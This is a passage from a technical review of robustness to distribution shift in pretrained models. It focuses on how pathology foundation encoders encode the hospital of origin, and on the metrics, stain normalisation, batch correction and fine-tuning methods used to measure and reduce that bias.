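Most of this evidence comes from images. Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, looked for patterns in 116 trained models for seven kinds of data, including text, time series and proteins. They asked whether a model's weights reveal how much accuracy it will lose under a shift. Several of their statistics measure how a weight matrix *W* spreads its strength over different directions, for example its stable rank:

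$$\mathrm{sr}(W) = \frac{\lVert W\rVert_F^2}{\lVert W\rVert_2^2}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared strengths in all directions, and the denominator is the squared strength in the strongest direction. A matrix with four equally strong directions has a stable rank of 4, and a matrix with a single dominant direction has a stable rank close to 1.

No single statistic predicted robustness well across all the models, so the models were divided into groups and the best statistic was chosen for each. The table shows the average strength of the correlation between these statistics and the loss of accuracy.

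| Grouping | Number of groups | Average correlation (ignoring sign) |
|---|---|---|
| All models together | 1 | 0.245 |
| By training objective | 4 | 0.478 |
| By architecture | 8 | 0.745 |
| By architecture and objective, with some groups also divided by field | 15 | 0.824 |

The correlations within groups may exaggerate how much architecture matters relative to the objective, because high correlations are easier to find in smaller groups, especially when the researchers can choose a different statistic for each. Some of the 15 groups contain only five models, and two of those five-model groups have a perfect correlation. The number of weights, a much simpler predictor, had an average correlation of 0.686 and did at least as well as the chosen statistic in six groups.

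The direction of the relationship between average stable rank and loss also depended on the data. A higher average stable rank went with larger losses among transformers trained to fill in hidden words, but with smaller losses among similar transformers trained on protein sequences. Bae and colleagues suggest that narrow training data can reverse the direction. The directions they predicted in advance were correct in three later tests on models for brain recordings, proteins and DNA, though the protein and DNA tests each compared only two models.

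They also tried to improve robustness by keeping only the 64 strongest directions in a representation. In text models, this reduced the loss of accuracy under shift by 24%, but the models kept only 87.5% of their ordinary accuracy. A smaller drop can simply mean a worse model, as with random guessing. For example, with these percentages, a model that falls from 80% to 60% accuracy under a shift would instead fall from 70% to about 55%, which is worse in both settings.

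The study does not establish whether the objective or the data causes robustness, because its models differ in many ways. Its most useful finding for this question is that the same objective can have different effects in different fields, so conclusions from photographs may not apply to other fields.

### Comparing models with different training data

Much of the argument that robustness comes from the data depends on effective robustness, a measure that uses ImageNet as the ordinary test. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what counts as ordinary data for a model trained on the web. They defend the comparison by arguing that the change from photographs to sketches hardly affects people, so it should not affect an ideal model either, whatever its training data.

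Comparing CLIP's robustness with that of ImageNet models is reasonable for choosing which model to use. Someone who needs to classify sketches benefits from CLIP's accuracy on them regardless of how CLIP acquired it. But the comparison is unfair to ImageNet models if the question is whether a training method works on kinds of data absent from training. A model trained on equal numbers of photographs and sketches might do equally well on both and have high effective robustness, even though neither would be a distribution shift for it.

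*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* proposes one solution, which is to measure ordinary accuracy on several test sets that together cover the training data of all the models. CLIP's advantage shrinks under this measure. Another solution is to train the models on the same images, as Fang et al. and Feuer et al. did to compare captions with labels. Mayilvahanan et al. removed images in the test set's style from the training data. This measures generalisation most directly but requires defining the style and training new models. None of these solutions is fully available for models whose training data are secret.

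### Is collecting diverse data a form of domain knowledge?

Choosing diverse training data arguably requires domain-specific knowledge, because somebody has to know which variety will matter. The six data sources that Nguyen and colleagues compared had different strengths, so choosing well among them required some idea of the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could control whether CLIP was robust to drawings by including drawings in the training data or leaving them out. Captions also bring in human knowledge. A person who writes "my dog asleep" under a sketch has decided that the dog matters more than the pencil strokes, and CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images.

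The other answer is that collecting data at large scale is fundamentally different from domain-specific design. Nobody at OpenAI had to specify that a drawn dog is still a dog, and the same procedure would work on any data that come with descriptions. The clustering in DINOv3 doesn't need descriptions or a list of subjects, but it does need a good encoder to judge which images are similar. Siméoni and colleagues used DINOv2, whose training images Meta had chosen for their similarity to curated datasets.

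Robustness comes partly from the training objective and partly from the data, and the balance depends on the field. If domain knowledge is simply information, as Ebtekar and colleagues treat it, web-scale training uses an enormous amount of it, but developers do not have to write it down. For everyday photographs, the public has already produced and described the images, so using them takes little extra work. In a field such as pathology, someone must first decide which hospitals, scanners and diseases to include to build a diverse dataset, and that decision takes the kind of expertise that generic methods are meant to do without.

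## Does generic pretraining stay robust beyond everyday photographs?

Pathology is a good field for testing how well generic pretraining works without domain-specific knowledge. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue. Laboratories usually stain these slices with a purple dye and a pink dye, then scan them. Laboratories apply the dyes differently and scanners reproduce colours differently, so slides from one hospital can look much more purple than slides from another. The hospital is therefore a spurious feature, and because it is recorded for every slide, researchers can measure how strongly a representation depends on it. The results may not hold for other fields, such as speech or tables.

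### How pathology encoders learn

A scanned tissue slide is far too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut it into small tiles, often 224 pixels wide, and train the encoder on those. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), early systems used encoders trained on ImageNet photographs, which transferred poorly to tissue; contrastive training on tissue came next, and most recent encoders use DINOv2 or DINOv3. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (2023), which introduced the encoder UNI, applied both DINOv2 losses to tissue, one for matching crops and one for predicting hidden patches.

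These losses work on tissue without modification, but the two views are crops of one tile, from the same laboratory and scanner, so training does not push the encoder to discard the hospital's typical look. Random colour changes disguise some of it, but they were designed for photographs. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised Learning on Diverse Pathology Datasets* (2022) found the recipe for photographs inferior to distortions that imitate differences in staining. It also dropped solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, because earlier work had warned that this makes tissue look unrealistic. *StainNet* (2025), an encoder for less common stains, however, kept solarisation and the usual colour changes. *DaX* (2026) starts from a DINOv3 encoder trained on photographs and adds training on tissue at continuously varying magnification, because pathologists look at both the layout of a tissue and its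 individual cells.

### The robustness index

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced a simple measure of the hospital's influence. For each tile *i*, they find the *k* = 50 tiles with the most similar representations and compute

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

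where *y* is the cancer type and *c* the hospital. The numerator counts neighbours with the same cancer type, and the denominator counts neighbours from the same hospital. A value above 1 means that the cancer type shapes the neighbourhoods more than the hospital does.

Of ten encoders tested on 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and five hospitals, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. A linear classifier on the frozen representations identified the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%.

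The hospital a tile came from also affected how classifiers got it wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a tile by a vote among the most similar tiles, so de Jong and colleagues checked which tiles had voted for wrong labels in breast and colon cancer, for which they had tiles from all five hospitals. If the hospital did not matter, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same hospital as the misclassified tile. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-label neighbours did. A linear classifier could in principle ignore the directions that encode the hospital, but it also made more errors on the tiles that the nearest-neighbour classifier had misclassified in this way.

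Neighbours that share both the cancer type and the hospital count on both sides of this ratio and pull it towards 1. Suppose that 80 of 100 neighbours share both, 12 share only the cancer type and 8 share only the hospital. The index is then 92/88, or 1.05, although the informative neighbours favour the cancer type by three to two. Kömen and colleagues, who built the benchmark PathoROB from tissue tiles of 34 medical centres, therefore use a second version:

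$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

*SO* is the number of neighbours with the same biology from a different hospital, and *OS* is the number with different biology from the same hospital. This version ranges from 0 to 1, and the example gives 0.6. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues found values between 0.463 and 0.877 for 20 encoders, and a correlation of 0.692 between robustness and the amount of training data.

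### More slides or different training?

A correlation of that size allows large exceptions. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) reports results for 20 encoders and an ordinary DINOv2 encoder trained only on photographs. The table shows some of the results on Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from two hospitals, with accuracies from nearest-neighbour classifiers.

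| Encoder | Training | Slides | Tumour or normal | Hospital | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | DINO, then predicting hidden representations | 177,000 | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 |
| Virchow2 | DINOv2 | 3.1 million | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 |
| CONCHv1.5 | DINOv2, then captions | 100,000 | 97.1% | 91.3% | 0.774 |
| UNI2-h | DINOv2 | over 350,000 | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 |
| MUSK | images and text | 33,000 | 95.8% | 98.3% | 0.366 |
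| UNI | DINOv2 | 100,000 | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 |
| Hibou-L | DINOv2 | over 1 million | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 |
| DINOv2 | photographs only | none | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 |

Virchow2 and Hibou-L both used DINOv2 on more than a million slides, yet they are near opposite ends of the robustness scale, so neither the objective nor the number of slides is enough to produce robustness. Virchow2 is the more robust of the two, but its training was not purely generic because its developers adapted the augmentations to pathology. *Atlas 2* (2026) trained a model on 5.5 million slides from three institutions and reports that it was the most robust of the models compared.

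The photograph-trained encoder had a higher index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. It beat one of them on a second dataset and six on a third. However, it recognised disease less well. On the dataset with four cancer types, its accuracy was 60.7%, while most pathology encoders were above 75%. Pretraining on tissue clearly added information about disease to the encoders' representations, but in many cases it added even more about the hospital.

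CONCHv1.5 is an unusually direct test of captions because its image encoder started from UNI. The index rose from 0.108 to 0.774 after further training on 1.26 million captioned images. This fits Ruan and colleagues' idea that captions work as augmentations, since a caption is more likely to mention a tumour than the shade of the dye. But the captioned images came from research articles and teaching material, so their sources were probably also more varied. MUSK, which also learned from text, scored only 0.366.

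Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in the second index. It looks only at a fixed number of neighbours, 11 on Camelyon, and most of these share both the diagnosis and the hospital. As a result, between 54% and 90% of the tiles did not count towards an encoder's score at all, and different tiles dropped out for different encoders. Their alternative gives every tile a score:

$$\mathrm{CRoMa}(i) = \frac{d^{OS}(i) - d^{SO}(i)}{d^{OS}(i) + d^{SO}(i)}$$

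Here *d*^SO is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same biology from another hospital, and *d*^OS is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with different biology from the same hospital. The best median on Camelyon was 0.20, meaning the same-hospital tiles were typically 1.5 times as far away as the same-biology tiles. Hibou-L had the worst median, at −0.44.

The two measures rank the encoders almost identically, so the earlier comparisons still hold. The new measure also shows how the encoders do in the worst cases. Even for Virchow2, the hospital outweighed the diagnosis in 13% of tiles, and every encoder had a negative average score on its worst tenth of tiles. A hospital that chose an encoder by its average score could still get unreliable results for some kinds of tissue.

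### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Encoding the hospital in a representation does no harm if the classifier on top ignores it. To test whether classifiers ignore it, Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which the hospital and the diagnosis were increasingly correlated, then tested them on data in which the two were independent. They measured the correlation by Cramér's *V*, which is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if, say, all tumours come from one hospital and all normal tissue from the other. Encoders with a higher median CRoMa lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three datasets. The rank correlations were weaker for hospitals absent from training, at 0.64 to 0.85, partly because those hospitals also differ in other ways.

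Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, extended this test to whole slides. A second network combines the representations of all the tiles in a slide and predicts one diagnosis. They trained such networks at five levels of *V* and summarised the results by the area under the accuracy curve:

$$\mathrm{AUCC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{BACC}(V)\,dV$$

Balanced accuracy (BACC) counts each class equally, and a model that guesses scores 50%. The table shows the results with a combining network that learns how much weight to give each tile.

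| Encoder | Text in training | Skin | Lymph nodes | Breast | Lung | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | yes | 88.4% | 79.1% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| KEEP | yes | 82.0% | 54.8% | 85.7% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| Virchow2 | no | 88.6% | 65.5% | 66.6% | 68.0% | 72.2% |
| UNI2 | no | 87.6% | 63.6% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 71.9% |
| H-optimus-1 | no | 81.9% | 56.2% | 65.2% | 67.4% | 67.7% |
| KAIKO | no | 82.8% | 61.6% | 61.7% | 63.0% | 67.3% |

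The two encoders trained with text had the best averages. Their representations were also the least tied to the hospital, as measured by the robustness index and by how strongly slides cluster by hospital. But their advantage is concentrated in the breast and lung tasks, which involve classifying cancer subtypes. One possible reason is that captions often name the subtype, which would make the biological feature easier for a classifier to use. KEEP came last on lymph nodes. AUCC also combines accuracy with robustness, so a high value may partly reflect knowledge of the task.

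### Normalising stains and correcting hospitals

Stain normalisation tries to remove differences in stain colour before the image reaches the encoder. The usual method estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains and redraws the tile in the colours of a reference slide. This relies on domain-specific knowledge, because the method assumes that the colours come from a mixture of particular dyes. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), normalisation made every encoder's representations 5.5% to 20.5% less specific to the individual slide, but also somewhat less specific to the disease.

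Batch correction adjusts the representations instead. ComBat, a method from genetics, estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the values of each feature, then reverses those changes. It requires no knowledge of dyes, but like invariant risk minimisation it needs environment labels, in this case the hospital. According to Ebbert and Della Corte, Kömen and colleagues combined stain normalisation with batch correction and still could not eliminate the loss of accuracy across hospitals.

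Carretero and colleagues found that ComBat alone lowered the AUCC in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, dataset and combining network. Over all 48, the AUCC fell by 0.63 points on average. ComBat raised it in 9 of 12 combinations on lymph nodes but lowered it in 11 of 12 on breast cancer, and KEEP's AUCC fell by as much as 8.5 points.

This kind of correction is difficult when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose a feature averages 2 at one hospital and 5 at another. Removing the difference is right if the scanner caused it, but erases evidence of disease if the second hospital treats sicker patients. At *V* = 1, we cannot tell from the training slides which explanation is correct, much as we could not from the pooled data in Lin and colleagues' example. For a similar reason, De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital's influence from a finished representation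 without bias.

### Rescanning the same tissue

Recording the same tissue under different conditions avoids this ambiguity. The public dataset PLISM contains samples of 46 human tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of the same slide with 16,278 matching positions in each. Any difference between two scans of the same stained slice must come from the scanner. Different stains require neighbouring slices, so images with different stains match slightly less well.

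*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses these pairs as views. Its method, SPECTRA, takes tiles from 900 positions, each under the same two randomly chosen combinations of stain and scanner. The loss is nearly that of SimCLR, apart from a weighting for similar tissues that made little difference to robustness. But for a tile from one combination, all 900 candidates come from the other. Because the candidates share a stain and scanner, the network cannot use either to find the tile from the same position and has to match the tissue itself. SPECTRA trains small added components with less than 5% as many weights as the encoder, and the best versions appeared after 100 to 200 steps.

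Filiot and colleagues, at the company Waiv, also fine-tuned existing encoders but have not disclosed their recipe. Their ten encoders improved from 0.72 to 0.87 on average. The table gives the index, averaged over three datasets, for the five encoders that both groups fine-tuned. The starting values come from Filiot and colleagues, and SPECTRA's differ by at most 0.011.

| Encoder | Before | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
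|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

These gains are large compared with those from more pretraining. Virchow2 was trained on about twice as many slides as its predecessor, Virchow, with other changes to the training recipe. SPECTRA measured an index of 0.815 for Virchow and 0.861 for Virchow2, while fine-tuning Virchow on PLISM raised its index to 0.890. A modest amount of well-chosen data therefore improved robustness more than another 1.6 million slides and the recipe changes did, although fine-tuning started from an encoder that had already learned a great deal about tissue.

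The SPECTRA figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used that benchmark to decide when to stop training. Other tests are more independent. On 38 slide-level tasks, average AUC rose by 0.009 to 0.038 for all seven fine-tuned encoders. When encoders had to find a matching tile among 256, using stains and scanners absent from fine-tuning, accuracy across stains rose from 56–83% to 88–93%.

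On one cancer classification dataset, drawn from the public collection The Cancer Genome Atlas, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. In this collection, the hospital that supplied a sample can indicate its cancer type. The encoders may have lost this shortcut or real information about disease, and the experiments don't show which. Confidence estimates also became less reliable for four of the seven encoders.

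Filiot and colleagues offer a reason why correcting only the final representation is not enough. In a two-dimensional plot, changing the scanner seemed only to shift all the representations together, which ComBat should be able to undo. But when they tested how well each layer of H-optimus-0 could find the same tissue under another scanner, fine-tuning had improved the intermediate layers too. The fine-tuned network reached a given level of accuracy about eight layers earlier than the original. This suggests that fine-tuning does more than correct a shift at the end, although they did not compare it directly with ComBat.

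Both methods change the encoder, but slightly more varied training data for the downstream task can also help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (2026) tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours under controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several pathology encoders performed well despite these changes, particularly when the task's training data included a few slides with varied staining.

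### Differences within one hospital

Representations that are consistent across hospitals may still vary between patients. Ebbert and Della Corte tested how well seven encoders distinguished normal prostate tissue from three grades of cancer, using nine slides from different patients at one hospital. A nearest-neighbour classifier was 72% to 80% accurate when its training data included tiles from the same slide, but only 47% to 60% accurate on a slide it had not seen. The representations also predicted which slide a tile came from with at least 81% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

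Virchow2, the most robust encoder in the study by de Jong and colleagues, had the smallest share of neighbours from the same slide but tied for last on unseen slides, at 47.2%. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, did best on them, at 59.7%, even though it encoded slide identity most strongly. Nine slides are too few to rank encoders with confidence. Still, a representation that depends little on a slide's source does not necessarily separate cancer grades well, and training on the right tissue may help more than making the encoder more robust to differences between hospitals.
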